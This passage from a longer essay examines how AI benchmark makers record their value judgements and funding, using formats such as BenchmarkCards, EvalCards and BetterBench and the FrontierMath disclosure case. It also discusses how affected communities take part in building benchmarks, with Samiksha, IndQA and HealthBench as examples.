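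Some benchmark makers already write down some of their value judgements. MLCommons, an industry consortium, describes the intended use of version 0.5 of its AI Safety benchmark as an adult chatting in English with a general-purpose assistant, in Western Europe or North America. It also describes three kinds of user: a typical adult, an adult with malicious intentions and an adult at risk of harm, the last two without technical sophistication. Someone building a tutor for children in Kenya can see from this that the benchmark's makers had other users in mind. These descriptions don't include the reasons for choosing those regions and kinds of user.

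### Datasheets and benchmark cards

Most documentation formats for benchmarks derive from datasheets for datasets, which Timnit Gebru and colleagues proposed in 2018. They modelled the format on the sheets that manufacturers supply with electronic components. A dataset's creators answer questions about its purpose, contents, collection, labelling, uses, distribution and maintenance. Several questions directly concern values and interests: why the creators made the dataset, on whose behalf, who funded it, and which tasks it should not be used for. But a datasheet covers only the data and has no natural place for the metric or the rule that combines tasks into one score, so the toxicity team's weight of 3 could easily go unrecorded.

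*BenchmarkCards* (Sokol, Daly and colleagues, 2024) presents a 30-field template for documenting a whole benchmark. The fields fall into six groups: basic details, purpose and users, data, methodology, targeted risks, and ethical and legal considerations. Most hold technical facts, such as dataset size or the formula for the score. Creators can express value judgements in a few fields, mainly those for the goal, limitations, out-of-scope uses, guidance on interpreting scores, and the harm that might follow if a model does badly. Sokol and colleagues also invite makers of risk benchmarks to write down their assumptions, including which demographic groups they considered, what criteria the annotators used and how the team resolved disagreements.

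The template has no field for rejected alternatives, or for the creators' names and funding source, which a datasheet includes. Sokol and colleagues also let creators skip sections that seem irrelevant. For example, a performance benchmark might have no targeted risks to describe. This keeps the form short, but it can give the impression that tests of ability involve no value judgements. SuperGLUE weights its eight language tasks equally because its creators lacked a fair criterion for weighting them differently. They could have filled in every field that seemed relevant without giving that reason.

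The sample card for BBQ, the social-bias benchmark, lists under limitations that BBQ covers only US English and certain categories of bias, which is a useful warning to a developer in India. The entry for out-of-scope uses, "Deploying models without addressing biases", is advice about deployment and doesn't help anyone interpret a BBQ score. A more useful entry would be that high accuracy may reflect careful reading more than an absence of bias, as Desai and colleagues' correlations suggest. Their study came out later, so someone would have had to update the card to include this warning.

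Sokol and colleagues tested the template in two user studies. In one, they interviewed researchers and practitioners about how they find and choose benchmarks, then showed them sample cards and asked whether these would help. In the other, they used a program to write cards for existing benchmarks from the published papers, and asked the benchmarks' original authors to check the cards for errors, gaps and poor organisation. Sokol and colleagues report that the cards made documentation clearer and helped users tell similar benchmarks apart, and that the original authors thought the cards represented their work accurately.

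These are opinions about the cards, and they don't show whether the cards helped anyone choose a better benchmark. The second study is also limited because a program can only summarise what is in a paper. The authors' approval shows that the summaries were fair, but if the authors never published the reason for a choice, they may not notice that the card omits it too.

Cards may also reveal gaps in the field that no single team chose. Sokol and colleagues sorted more than 130 benchmarks by the risks they address and found many on bias but few on other risks, such as the effect of language models on jobs. Each team may have had good reasons for choosing its topic, but the field as a whole neglected subjects that matter a great deal to the public.

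### Formats for reporting results

Other formats describe an evaluation or a model's results and leave most details of the benchmark to a separate document. *EvalCards* (Dhar, Sánchez Villegas and colleagues, 2025) reviews 68 papers about poor reporting and presents a short form for a model's developer to complete. The form lists the types of input and output tested, the languages, the safety tests, any risk assessment by outsiders, and the benchmark, metric and score for each ability.

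Nearly all of this is technical, but the blank fields can be informative. On the EvalCard for Qwen3-4B-Base, a small open-weight model, the developer's evaluations cover 63 languages, while the rows for safety tests and outside assessments are empty. The card for a version of OLMo 2, another open model, lists a safety score of 80.6 without a metric, so a reader can't tell from the card what counted as safe. Dhar and colleagues suggest linking each result to a benchmark card where one exists, but this helps only if the benchmark's makers have written down a definition.

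In EvalCards, Dhar and colleagues want developers to publish a form for challenging their claims, name the team that will respond and set a timetable for decisions. This would help in disputes about values, because anyone who disagreed with a recorded judgement would have somebody to write to.

*Eval Factsheets* (Bordes et al., 2025) proposes a questionnaire with five headings. Context covers who made the evaluation and when, scope covers what it evaluates, structure covers the material it consists of, and method covers how it works. The fifth heading, alignment, covers whether the evaluation is reliable, valid and robust, which is different from the word's usual meaning in AI safety. Creators could record a contested definition under scope and name themselves under context, but no heading is specifically about why they preferred that definition to another.

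Evaluation Cards, released in June 2026, works very differently from the similarly named EvalCards. Reuel and colleagues built it as a website that automatically collects information from databases of test results, catalogues of models and machine-written benchmark cards in Sokol and colleagues' format. (Anka Reuel is the first author of both this paper and BetterBench.) Researchers can see the detailed settings of a test. Policymakers and other non-specialists can read a plain-language summary with notes on what the benchmark measures, its main caveat and whom it is for.

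The site reuses the benchmark-card fields, so it has fields for limitations and out-of-scope uses but not for funders or rejected alternatives. It adds a field for a link to a preregistration, a plan that a team publishes before it sees the results. If the toxicity team had preregistered a weight of 2, outsiders would know that it changed the weight later. Apart from this field, Reuel and colleagues mostly leave out decisions that a team makes during development, such as changes after a pilot. They argue that fewer evaluators would adopt the format if they had to supply unpublished information, as happened with earlier reporting tools. That is practical for a site that collects existing documents, but teams make many of their value judgements during development.

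### BetterBench's criterion for normative assumptions

One of the 46 criteria in the BetterBench scoring system explicitly addresses normative assumptions. This criterion applies when a benchmark measures a property that varies between cultures, such as politeness. Reviewers give 0, 5, 10 or 15 points. The table lists what earns each score, with invented examples for a politeness benchmark.

| Points | What the benchmark's makers have done | Example |
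|---|---|---|
| 0 | Stated no assumptions | "We measure politeness." |
| 5 | Acknowledged that culture matters, without stating their assumptions | "Politeness differs between cultures." |
| 10 | Stated their assumptions, but explained incompletely how these shape the definition and the test | "We follow the norms of American office email." |
| 15 | Stated the cultural context and values clearly and explained how they define and measure the property | The same, plus who the annotators were, which signs of politeness they looked for and how these affect the score |

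The scale is well designed in one respect, because a vague remark about cultural differences earns only a third of the points. For full marks, the makers must commit to a particular culture and explain what that implies for the test.

The criterion's scope is too narrow. A mathematics benchmark doesn't measure anything that varies much between cultures, so its makers may not have to respond to the criterion, even though they too have decided which topics matter and how to weight them. Reviewers also award points for explaining the choice of metric, discussing limitations, saying how people should and shouldn't interpret a score, and documenting how the team built the benchmark, including the trade-offs it considered. Some of these other criteria partly fill the gap, and the last comes closest to covering the alternatives a team rejected. None of the 46 criteria concerns funding.

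Reuel and colleagues also made value judgements when they chose their criteria. They interviewed more than 20 benchmark developers, model developers, model users, researchers and policymakers, and kept only the criteria on which they and the interviewees agreed. The groups did not include people affected by AI systems they don't use. Criteria are weighted equally within each stage of the benchmark's life cycle, so the one on normative assumptions counts as much as the one on providing a file that lists the required software. Because there are 19 documentation criteria, a benchmark could get 0 on normative assumptions and 15 on each of the others, and still score 14.2 out of 15 for documentation.

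The next table compares the main formats with the six parts of a useful record.

| Part of the record | Datasheets | BenchmarkCards | BetterBench criteria | EvalCards | Evaluation Cards |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Decision | For the data | Partly | Yes | No | Partly |
| Alternatives rejected | No | No | Partly, as trade-offs | No | No |
| Reason | Purpose of the dataset | Goal of the benchmark | Yes | No | Goal of the benchmark |
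| Who decided | Creators | No | Experts and annotators | No | No |
| Who paid | Yes | No | No | No | No |
| Uses ruled out | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |

A team could cover most of the rows by combining a datasheet with BetterBench's criteria, but it would have to add the rejected alternatives on its own initiative.

### What NeurIPS requires

NeurIPS, one of the largest machine-learning conferences, has a separate track for datasets and benchmarks. Its rules have more force than a voluntary template because researchers want to publish there. Under the 2025 rules, authors had to give reviewers access to their data and code at submission, and to describe new datasets in Croissant, a standard machine-readable format for metadata. The organisers could reject papers that did not comply without reviewing them.

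Croissant's core covers technical facts, such as a dataset's licence, files and structure. An optional extension has fields for annotators' demographics, known biases and intended uses. The requirement should close a gap, since BetterBench's reviewers found almost no benchmark with standardised metadata in 2024. But a valid Croissant file can leave out every value judgement behind the benchmark.

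NeurIPS authors also complete a checklist. The version attached to *BetterBench* includes questions about limitations, possible harm to society, consent for the use of people's data, offensive content and the wages of research participants. Authors answer yes, no or not applicable. The instructions strongly encourage but don't require them to justify their answers. The checklist has no question about whose definition of a construct they adopted.

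NeurIPS does require accepted papers to disclose their funding. The Evaluation Cards paper lists OpenAI, Google and Microsoft among the supporters of one of its authors. Funding seems to be the only part of the sample entry on which the conference demands a direct answer from everyone. The requirement is also easy to enforce, because an editor can see whether the statement is there, but judging whether a team has given its real reason for a weight is much harder.

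### How often creators keep records

The 24 benchmarks assessed in BetterBench averaged 10.1 out of 15 for documentation. Reuel and colleagues consider a benchmark that scores 10 reasonably good, because its makers at least partly met the average criterion. At least two of the researchers reviewed each benchmark and had to agree on the scores. They gave priority to widely used benchmarks, including those that companies report when they release a model, so the average is weak evidence about obscure ones.

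BetterBench does not report how often benchmark makers state their normative assumptions. The paper gives averages for each stage, and the team publishes scores for individual criteria on the BetterBench website. With a documentation average of 10.1, scores for stating assumptions could be good or very poor, because the other 18 criteria largely determine the average. The technical results are clearer. Of the 24 benchmarks, 17 lacked an easy way to reproduce the published results and 14 had no measure of statistical uncertainty.

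In a much larger review of 445 benchmarks, Bean and colleagues found that only about half of the papers offered evidence of construct validity. Even those papers may include little about values. For example, a team can show that its toxicity scores agree with those of an established test without mentioning that both tests use the same group's idea of an insult.

The best evidence on how papers document the people involved comes from question-answering benchmarks. In *Social Bias in Popular Question-Answering Benchmarks*, Kraft, Simon and Schimmler (2025) read 30 papers that introduced such benchmarks and analysed the data of 20 of them. Most of the papers contained too little information about who helped make the benchmark, especially the annotators. Only one described steps to make the content socially representative. The researchers also found imbalances of gender, religion and geography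 in the data, and readers usually could not check whether the annotators' backgrounds explained them.

The most striking figure comes from Evaluation Cards. Reuel and colleagues checked 635 benchmarks against a list of 28 fields and found a median completeness of 10.7%, the equivalent of three fields filled in. The audit covered about 102,000 test results for 5,816 models. (The abstract and the body of the paper differ slightly on the number of results, and on whether the team interviewed 10 people or 12, although it lists 12.)

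The median completeness of 10.7% is a poor measure of how much benchmark creators documented. Only 211 of the 635 benchmarks had a machine-written card in the system, so the median falls among those without one. Among the benchmarks with results for GPT-5, those with a card were 93% complete and the rest 11%. The creators of a benchmark without a card may still have published detailed documentation elsewhere. The 10.7% does show how little a person learns from looking up scores on the site. The 93% also needs careful interpretation, because none of the fields it covers is for a funder or a rejected alternative.

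The same audit has firmer evidence about people who report scores. For 96.5% of the combinations of model, benchmark and metric, the published information lacked at least one basic setting, usually the maximum length of a reply or the temperature, which controls how much a model's answers vary. In 180 cases, both a model's developer and an outsider had reported a result for the same model and benchmark. The outsiders reported 16.6% of the basic settings on average, and the developers reported none. These settings are uncontroversial and take seconds to copy from a program, so embarrassment about value judgements can't be the whole explanation for poor records, and many people probably don't expect anyone to look at them.

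None of these studies counted how often teams name the alternatives they rejected. Every benchmark in the Evaluation Cards audit had an empty preregistration field, but this is also weak evidence because the site does not yet link to preregistration systems.

### FrontierMath and its missing funder

Epoch AI released FrontierMath in November 2024 but acknowledged OpenAI's support only in December, when OpenAI announced o3. The following month, Epoch AI clarified that OpenAI had commissioned and owned the 300 problems that form the core of the benchmark. OpenAI also had access to the problems and their solutions, except for the solutions to 50 problems that Epoch AI was keeping back for independent tests.

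Tamay Besiroglu, one of Epoch AI's leaders, said the contract had prevented Epoch AI from disclosing the funding and OpenAI's access until around the launch of o3. He called the lack of transparency a mistake and said Epoch AI should have negotiated harder for the right to tell its contributors. Some of the mathematicians who wrote problems knew that an AI company was paying, but Epoch AI had not told all of them and had not named the company.

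The missing information affected what people could reasonably decide. A mathematician might have refused to write problems for OpenAI, or asked for a written promise about training. A journalist might have reported o3's score more cautiously. Researchers who took FrontierMath for an independent group's view of which mathematics matters would have wanted to know that a model developer had commissioned the core of it. None of this shows that the score was inflated, and a company may have honest reasons to pay for a difficult test, since it needs one to measure progress.

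Only some of the documentation formats would have prompted Epoch AI to name its funder. A datasheet includes a question about funding. A benchmark card does not, and neither does Evaluation Cards, a site that labels results by whether the model's developer or someone else reported them. The site lists FrontierMath among the benchmarks for which only OpenAI has reported a GPT-5 score. The label helps identify who ran the test, but it doesn't cover who paid for the questions.

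A compulsory funding field could not have released Epoch AI from its contract, but it could have helped if "withheld under contract" had been an acceptable answer. Readers would have known that there was an undisclosed funder, and Epoch AI would have had a reason to raise the issue of disclosure before it signed.

### Objections to documentation

Many researchers find documentation a chore, and the designers of new formats agree. Reuel and colleagues write that manual forms and checklists demand a lot of attention, duplicate work teams have already done for other documents, and are not widely used. Strict standards can also be unfair. The BetterBench team warns that a requirement to involve domain experts is harder for researchers with less money and fewer connections to meet, and so could reduce the variety of people who create benchmarks.

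This is a good argument against long forms. Most of the 30 fields on a benchmark card repeat facts from the paper, and a program can copy them. It is a much weaker argument against recording value judgements, because a team makes only a few that matter and has already discussed them. Half a dozen entries like the sample would fit on about two pages. They take little time to write on the day of the decision, but much longer if a student has to reconstruct them from old emails a year later.

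Boilerplate is a more serious problem. People who have to fill in a box often write something harmless, like the warning on the BBQ card against deploying models without addressing biases. Even specialists do it. When the BetterBench team filled in its own checklist for BetterBench, it answered "yes" to the question about normative assumptions without justifying the answer, although it justified its other answers. The team discusses some of those assumptions elsewhere in the paper, including the equal weighting of criteria, but a reader who relied on the checklist would miss them.

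More specific questions can make boilerplate harder to write. A team asked to "describe your normative assumptions" can answer with a general remark, but a team asked "Which other weight did you consider, and which model would have won with it?" needs to give a number and a name, which other people can check against the published results. Graded scales like BetterBench's also help, because a general remark earns fewer points than a specific one. Teams can still lie under either method, though giving a specific false answer is riskier than writing something vague.

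High marks for documentation can also mislead, because a company might advertise that a benchmark's record is 93% complete as if that made the benchmark good. Reuel and colleagues give no grades or pass marks for this reason, though they admit that people may misread the scores anyway. They also say that their list of fields reflects a literature with too much work on English and on the largest models. Once everyone uses the same form, people can more easily overlook whatever it omits.

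The newest objection is that a language model can now fill in the whole form without the creators having to think about it. Gebru and colleagues foresaw this in their proposal for datasheets and said that nobody should automate the process, because they wanted dataset creators to reflect on what they were doing. A machine-written card does almost nothing to serve that aim.

A record also informs people who had no part in making the benchmark, and a machine-written card can be valuable to them. A hospital manager comparing thirty benchmarks needs correct summaries, whoever wrote them. The program that writes the cards in Evaluation Cards stores the source and evidence for each field, and flags statements that the source material may not support. This catches some fabricated statements but is less effective against omissions, because the program checks accuracy and not completeness. A field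 can pass if it correctly states a minor limitation but leaves out the main one.

The reasons for value judgements are the hardest part of the documentation to automate. The first FrontierMath paper did not mention OpenAI, so a program could not have learned of its involvement by reading the paper. A program that reads "we weight misses by 3" can only guess why, and its guess may sound better than the real explanation. With access to a team's meeting notes and early drafts, a language model could recover much more, including rejected options if someone had mentioned them there. It would be reasonable for software to fill in the technical fields and for a named team member to write or approve each reason, leaving the field blank if nobody remembers.

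## How affected communities take part in building a benchmark

In the invented record for the toxicity benchmark, four researchers set the weight for a missed comment after meeting twelve forum members and three moderators. The members influenced the decision, but they could not have stopped the researchers from keeping the weight at 2. The phrase "the community took part" would fairly describe this arrangement, as well as one in which the members voted on the weight or ran the whole benchmark.

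### Being consulted and deciding

Sherry Arnstein, a former US government adviser on citizen participation, complained that officials used that term for very different arrangements. In *A Ladder of Citizen Participation* (Arnstein, 1969), she sorted these arrangements into eight rungs by how much power citizens have over the result. The table shows her three groups of rungs, with invented examples for the toxicity benchmark.

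| Rungs | Arnstein's name for the group | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Manipulation, therapy | Non-participation | Members sign a letter praising a benchmark that nobody has explained to them |
| Informing, consultation, placation | Tokenism | Members say which weight they prefer, and the researchers choose |
| Partnership, delegated power, citizen control | Citizen power | Members vote on the weight, and the researchers have to use it |

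Consultation ranks low on Arnstein's ladder because the people in charge can listen politely and then do what they had planned. Arnstein describes a meeting in New Haven, Connecticut, about a grant proposal that residents had not helped to write. An official asked for a show of hands on each part of the proposal, such as a health clinic. An observer thought this was a little like asking who favours motherhood. Such meetings can leave residents worse off, because officials can say afterwards that they considered every side.

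But consultation sometimes works. In Denver, planners saw that local shopkeepers overcharged poor residents and concluded that the residents needed consumer education. The residents explained that the same shops gave them credit and were often the only place to cash a welfare cheque. The two sides agreed to replace the education programme with new credit institutions. Arnstein's ladder measures how much power people have, but a group with very little power may still improve a plan if the planners listen. Arnstein admits that the real world might need 150 rungs, and that neither citizens nor officials are a single bloc.

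In *The Participatory Turn in AI Design*, Delgado, Madaio and colleagues (2023) adapted earlier work on participation to AI and described four modes. People are consulted when they state preferences, for instance by ranking options. They are included when they discuss options defined by others, and they collaborate when they help create the options. They own a project when they decide both how it runs and what it produces. Delgado and colleagues don't claim that every project should aim for ownership. They also ask what is "on the table". This is useful for benchmarks because people may control one decision and have no say in the next.

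Researchers read 80 papers that described participatory AI projects. In 74 of the projects, the leaders chose who would take part. All 80 projects let participants influence the user interface, but only eight let them influence the model itself, for example its decision thresholds. None let them conclude that AI was the wrong solution, though this is partly because the researchers' search would have missed projects that dropped AI. Most of the projects built systems rather than benchmarks, but benchmark builders can also make the important decisions first and then invite people to comment only on the details.

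### What to test

Community members and local organisations helped build Samiksha, a benchmark of health questions for chatbots in India, at several stages. *Building Benchmarks from the Ground Up* (Hamna, Bhat and colleagues, 2026) describes the work, which took place between June and August 2025. Three organisations ran the project: Microsoft Research India, the Collective Intelligence Project (which works on public involvement in AI governance) and Karya (which offers paid digital work to people with few opportunities). They chose to test chatbots on healthcare in Hindi, Kannada and Malayalam.

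The researchers then interviewed representatives of five civil-society organisations that work on health with local communities, four of which had already deployed chatbots. They asked what health questions people put to a chatbot, where the technology could help or do harm, and what a safe and useful answer looks like. They had planned to collect sample questions with ideal answers, but soon switched to open conversations, in which the representatives raised topics the researchers might not have asked about. One organisation said its chatbot had never caught on because health workers would rather ask a colleague or search the web.

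The researchers sorted their notes into 15 themes and merged these into eight topics, including maternal health, chronic conditions and care of older relatives, plus a ninth category for everything else. The organisations said that people, and women in particular, may find it easier to ask a chatbot about a sensitive matter than to ask their family. The researchers therefore kept reproductive health as a topic and let question writers skip any topic they preferred to avoid.

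The five organisations influenced what Samiksha covers, but the researchers chose the subject before the first interview and drew up the final list. In Delgado and colleagues' terms, this is consultation. Even so, it happened earlier than usual, since only eight of the 80 projects they studied brought people in to help shape a system's scope and purpose.

OpenAI itself decided to start with India when it built IndQA, a benchmark on Indian culture and everyday life. *Introducing IndQA* (2025) gives two reasons: about a billion people there don't use English as their main language, and India is ChatGPT's second-largest market. Both are sensible reasons for a company, but a language community with few paying customers might wait a long time for a similar benchmark.

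### Which questions to write

Karya recruited 15 people to write Samiksha's questions, five for each language. They were between 19 and 36 years old, 11 were women, and 14 had at least an undergraduate education. All used chatbots regularly. They wrote 810 questions in total, about 54 each, by imagining what they would ask a doctor, nurse or pharmacist. Karya paid 10 rupees per question (a little over ten US cents), so a typical writer earned about 540 rupees, or six dollars, for this part of the work.

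Writing questions was harder than the transcription and translation they were used to. Some early questions sounded like a textbook, and coordinators sent these back with advice to add context and use everyday language. The finished questions contain details an outsider would struggle to invent. One woman had a caesarean six years ago, wants a vaginal birth this time and asks what to prepare for. Another writer has heard from a friend that women who wear jeans at night are less likely to have children. Another asks whom to believe, because their elderly relatives insist on breastfeeding straight after birth but hospital doctors prevent it.

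The writers chose the wording and substance of the questions, within topics that the researchers supplied. The researchers' sample questions also influenced the writers more than intended. For example, a sample about snakebite led to several questions about rat bites. The writers could only describe problems they knew. Nobody in the group was over 36, so the questions about old age come from people who look after older relatives, not from the relatives themselves. The topic itself was defined from a carer's point of view, as "caring for older family members".

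The team also tried to use questions from real chatbot users. With the users' informed consent, two of the organisations shared questions their chatbots had received. The 15 writers translated 260 of these into each language and adapted them to local conditions. Many of the questions made little sense outside the original conversation, or referred to medicines and government schemes that don't exist everywhere, so the team left all 780 versions out of the tests. This was a loss, because the newly written questions tend to be less urgent than the ones people ask when somebody is ill.

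OpenAI worked with 262 doctors from 60 countries to create 5,000 medical conversations in 49 languages for its health benchmark, HealthBench, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI says its latest models outperform doctors in medical benchmark*. For IndQA, 261 Indian experts, among them journalists, linguists, artists and a chess grandmaster, wrote 2,278 questions in 12 languages. Hinglish, a mixture of Hindi and English, was included because many people switch between the two.

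Experts wrote the questions for IndQA, but OpenAI made the final selection. It tested each question on its own strongest models, including GPT-4o, and kept only those that most of the models failed to answer acceptably. This leaves room to measure progress, but it can remove a question that matters to many families in Tamil Nadu because the models already answer it well. OpenAI warns that the filter may put its own models at a disadvantage against competitors. Because the filter removes easy questions, the scores are also a poor guide to how often a model gets Indian culture right.

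### How to grade the answers

The organisations that advised Samiksha wanted a chatbot to begin by asking for details, because people often leave out something important. They also wanted it to use familiar words, reassure people without prescribing, and take into account that many patients make decisions with their families. However, one organisation was happy with a slightly optimistic answer that sends the patient to a nearby clinic, while another wanted complete facts with references.

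The researchers reduced this advice to four criteria that people without medical training could apply:

- clarity and fluency
- helpfulness and relevance
- accuracy, as far as the grader can tell from general knowledge
- completeness and conciseness

These are reasonable criteria, but they could come from almost any chatbot benchmark. None mentions family or culture, although graders could consider both under helpfulness. The organisations also wanted chatbots to ask for missing details, but the test allows only one reply, and a reply that asks a question may look incomplete. Some of what the organisations said was therefore lost when the researchers turned it into a rubric. Hamna and colleagues plan to let organisations review topics, questions and rubrics in later rounds, which would let the organisations object to such losses.

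The team put the 810 questions to three models, Qwen3-235B, Llama 3.1 405B and Sarvam-M. Karya then paid 23 native speakers, 12 of whom had also written questions, 20 rupees per task to grade the answers. For each criterion, the graders chose "yes", "somewhat" or "no" and explained why in a voice note. They also compared the models' answers two at a time and picked the one they preferred. The researchers didn't define a good answer for these comparisons, so the graders had more freedom than in any other part of the project.

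Two language models, GPT-4o and Sarvam-M, acted as judges and graded the same answers. The researchers measured agreement with Pearson's correlation, which is 1 when two sets of scores rise and fall together perfectly and 0 when they have no linear relationship. The two judges' scores correlated at about 0.40, but each judge's scores correlated with the human graders' scores at only about 0.13. Squaring these correlations shows that one judge's scores account for about 16% of the variation in the other's, but less than 2% of the variation in the human graders' scores.

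The judges gave almost every answer close to full marks. People gave lower and more varied marks, and took off more for missing information, subtle errors and awkward language. Scores bunched near the top often correlate weakly with other scores, which may partly explain the low correlation between the judges' scores and people's. It can't be the whole explanation, because both judges' scores were bunched and they still agreed with each other much better than with people's. Inconsistency among the human graders could also have lowered the correlation.

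All the judges ranked Llama last, but in the paired comparisons the order of the top two models depended on the judge. The human graders preferred Qwen3 overall, while GPT-4o rated Sarvam-M higher. The researchers used Sarvam-M as a judge partly to test whether it would favour its own answers, but it gave Qwen3 the highest win rate. An organisation choosing between the top two models would therefore choose differently if it replaced its human graders with GPT-4o.

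The human graders may not have chosen the better medical adviser. They said they found accuracy hard to assess, and a confident, well-phrased mistake might have appealed to them. Hamna and colleagues want experts to grade accuracy and safety with a separate rubric. The models and judges are also from 2024 and 2025, and newer judges may agree with people more often. The swap shows that the choice of grader matters, but it is unclear whether it also matters who writes the questions, because nobody ran the same comparison on questions written without the community.

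### When experts write the criteria

HealthBench has a much more detailed rubric than Samiksha. According to a comparison in *ClinConsensus* (2026), the 262 doctors wrote 48,562 criteria, with a median of 11 per conversation, and OpenAI's GPT-4.1 grades the answers. Each criterion is worth between −10 and +10 points, and an answer receives all of them or none. The score is the number of points earned divided by the number available.

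A model can apply such specific criteria fairly well. *Does the Citation Matter?* (2026) compared GPT-4.1's decisions on 3,000 graded answers with those of doctors. The average of the F1 scores for "met" and "not met" was 0.707, close to the 0.709 that HealthBench's makers had reported. These numbers are not directly comparable with Samiksha's correlations, but checking whether an answer mentions a pregnancy test is plausibly easier for a judge than deciding whether the answer is helpful to a woman in rural Karnataka.

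Good agreement with doctors is useful only if the doctors wrote the right criteria. In *Beyond the Rubric*, Dey, S and colleagues (2025) used HealthBench to test Myna Bolo, a WhatsApp chatbot that the Mumbai charity Myna Mahila Foundation built to advise women on sexual and reproductive health. The chatbot answered 244 of the 330 questions they selected as suitable. Its scores were consistently low, although local health workers had rated several of the answers highly.

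Two of the researchers read the answers to find out why. When asked about the law on breastfeeding in public, the chatbot replied that India doesn't prohibit it and suggested using a shawl for privacy, but HealthBench's criterion required the answer to mention US law and differences between countries. For a question about the cost of a contraceptive coil, the chatbot gave Indian prices and said that government hospitals fit it for free, but the rubric required US insurance rules and a price in dollars. Another question read "heavy bleed 48 need red flags??". The chatbot interpreted 48 as a number of hours, while the rubric was written for a 48-year-old woman.

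Some of Dey and colleagues' examples are less convincing. A woman who had given birth two weeks earlier wrote that she was crying every day and asked for medicines or home remedies. Myna Bolo suggested herbal tea, warm milk, meditation and a visit to the doctor. The rubric gave points for naming antidepressants, and Dey and colleagues reasonably object that a chatbot shouldn't recommend prescription drugs. But many doctors would still want a stronger answer than Myna Bolo's. The question about breastfeeding gave no location, so a general-purpose chatbot had no reason to assume the user was in India. Dey and colleagues give examples but don't count how many of the 244 answers lost points unfairly, and they collaborated with the charity that made the chatbot.

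Its best point is that the benchmark lacked the perspective of the women the charity serves. Many of the questions and criteria seemed to come from health professionals, and the ideal answers sometimes ran to several hundred words. Doctors from 60 countries can bring a wide range of medical knowledge and still share a professional's idea of a thorough answer. The women, some of whom read with difficulty, had said they preferred a few clear next steps and a list of warning signs.

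A second group of experts can fix some of a benchmark's problems. For *JHealthBench-L* (2026), clinicians reviewed HealthBench criteria for use in Japan. In one conversation, a 50-year-old asks which cancer screening to have. Two criteria gave seven points each for listing other kinds of check-up and general lifestyle advice, while others in the same rubric took points off for straying from the question. The reviewer rewrote both criteria, and one now follows Japan's screening pathway. The review adapted the test to Japan and also corrected a contradiction that would have been a problem in any country.

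*GAPS* (2025) criticises HealthBench for a different reason: doctors wrote and weighted the criteria without clearly explaining why one matters more than another. GAPS instead generates criteria automatically from medical guidelines. This makes it easier to trace a criterion to its evidence, but it takes patients even further from the decision, since a program that only reads guidelines gives them no way to dispute one. Publishing the doctors' reasons would answer the same criticism without removing anyone from the process.

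OpenAI released HealthBench Professional in April 2026 alongside a version of ChatGPT for clinicians, and doctors again wrote the conversations and scored the answers, according to *OpenAI claims new ChatGPT model outperforms physicians on clinical tasks* in Becker's Physician Leadership. Doctors are the intended users of this product, so they are a much better choice for this benchmark than for one that tests a chatbot patients use at home. Patients are affected by the clinicians' version but do not use it themselves.

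### When laypeople define the metric

People with no technical training can also control the grading in detail. In *Empowering Affected Individuals to Shape AI Fairness Assessments*, Luo, Ghanta and colleagues (2026) asked 18 people without AI training to define fairness for a model that rates borrowers as good or bad credit risks. Each session took about 95 minutes, and participants received the equivalent of 20 dollars. They first explained in their own words what fairness meant to them. The researchers then showed them eight standard fairness metrics as examples, and the participants used a program to choose one, combine several or build a new one.

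One participant built this measure:

P(model predicts good credit | good credit in reality, foreign worker, has paid late in the past)

One measure is the share of reliable borrowers whom the model rates as good risks, among foreign workers who were once late with a payment. If the data include 40 such borrowers and the model rates 30 of them as good risks, the value is 75%. A standard comparison of all foreign workers with everyone else would not single out this group. Participants could also set how much unfairness they would tolerate, or require that gender play no part in the decision. When the program couldn't express a participant's idea, a researcher helped to make it precise and wrote the code during the session.

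The participants had far more power over the metric than Samiksha's advisers had over its rubric. But the researchers had picked the scenario, the dataset and the model, and no bank had agreed to use the results. The standard metrics may also have influenced what participants came up with, although the researchers presented them only as illustrations and saw no sign of this in a pilot. A benchmark maker could use the method for a single contested choice, such as how heavily to count a missed toxic comment. Johnson and colleagues made a related attempt to let a community define the criteria when they worked with blind people on how an image should show a guide cane.

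### Who owns the benchmark and can change it

People who write questions or criteria usually lose control of them once the benchmark is finished. The table compares who made the main decisions in the two OpenAI benchmarks and Samiksha.

| Decision | HealthBench | IndQA | Samiksha |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subject | OpenAI | OpenAI | The three partner organisations |
| Questions | OpenAI with 262 doctors | 261 experts, then a filter based on OpenAI's models | 15 paid community members, on topics drawn from interviews |
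| Grading criteria | Doctors | Experts | Researchers, using the advice of five organisations |
| Grading | GPT-4.1 | A language model | 23 paid community members, with two LLM judges for comparison |
| Later versions | OpenAI, though outsiders have adapted it | OpenAI | The partner organisations |

The last row matters because communities and their needs change. A government may replace a health scheme that a question mentions, or a word may become an insult. If the people affected can't correct the benchmark themselves, they have to persuade its owner to change it or build another one. Clinicians in Japan could rewrite parts of HealthBench because it is public, but they needed medical training, time and some technical help, so a patients' group would find it much harder to do the same.

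Some communities build the technology themselves. An early example is Masakhane, a community of African researchers who work on African languages and published an account of their participatory work on machine translation in 2020. *A Cross-Community Agenda for Speech AI* (Teleki, Wenzel and colleagues, 2026) describes it as developing AI "for and by Africans", and also mentions Te Hiku Media, which develops speech recognition for and by Māori people. Projects like these come closest to what Arnstein called citizen control, because the speakers of a language can choose the task, produce the data and decide whether a translation or transcript is good enough.

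A less demanding approach is to let communities charge for their data. In 2026, the Mozilla Data Collective, a platform for sharing datasets, introduced a feature that lets communities receive payment. This gives them an income and perhaps some bargaining power, but a buyer can pay for recordings of a language and still decide alone what counts as a correct transcript. Teleki and colleagues point out that a community can be represented in a dataset and still be poorly served by a system trained on it, and that community ownership does not settle how to evaluate the resulting system.

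A community that owns a benchmark needs people with technical skills, computing power and funding that lasts beyond one grant. Its most active members may not represent the rest, especially people who are poor, ill or unpopular within the community. Arnstein made a similar point about poor neighbourhoods, where organisers struggled to form a representative and accountable group. Wikibench, a tool Wikipedia editors use to select, label and discuss test items, draws on the community's existing rules for settling disputes, but most groups of patients or benefit claimants have no comparable rules.

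### What companies do

Many organisations now advise AI developers to involve the people their systems affect. Kallina, Bohné and Singh (2025), in *Stakeholder Participation for Responsible AI Development*, compared this advice with what companies do. They excluded advice written by companies and read 56 guidance documents from 29 organisations, including the OECD, the World Health Organization and Amnesty International. They then surveyed 130 people who work on AI and interviewed ten of them.

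The guidance gives five main reasons for participation. Of the 29 organisations, 26 wanted to shift decision-making power towards affected people, and 26 wanted developers to understand the setting in which people would use a system. Twenty-two hoped to anticipate risks better, 16 to increase public understanding and trust, and 15 to let the public scrutinise systems.

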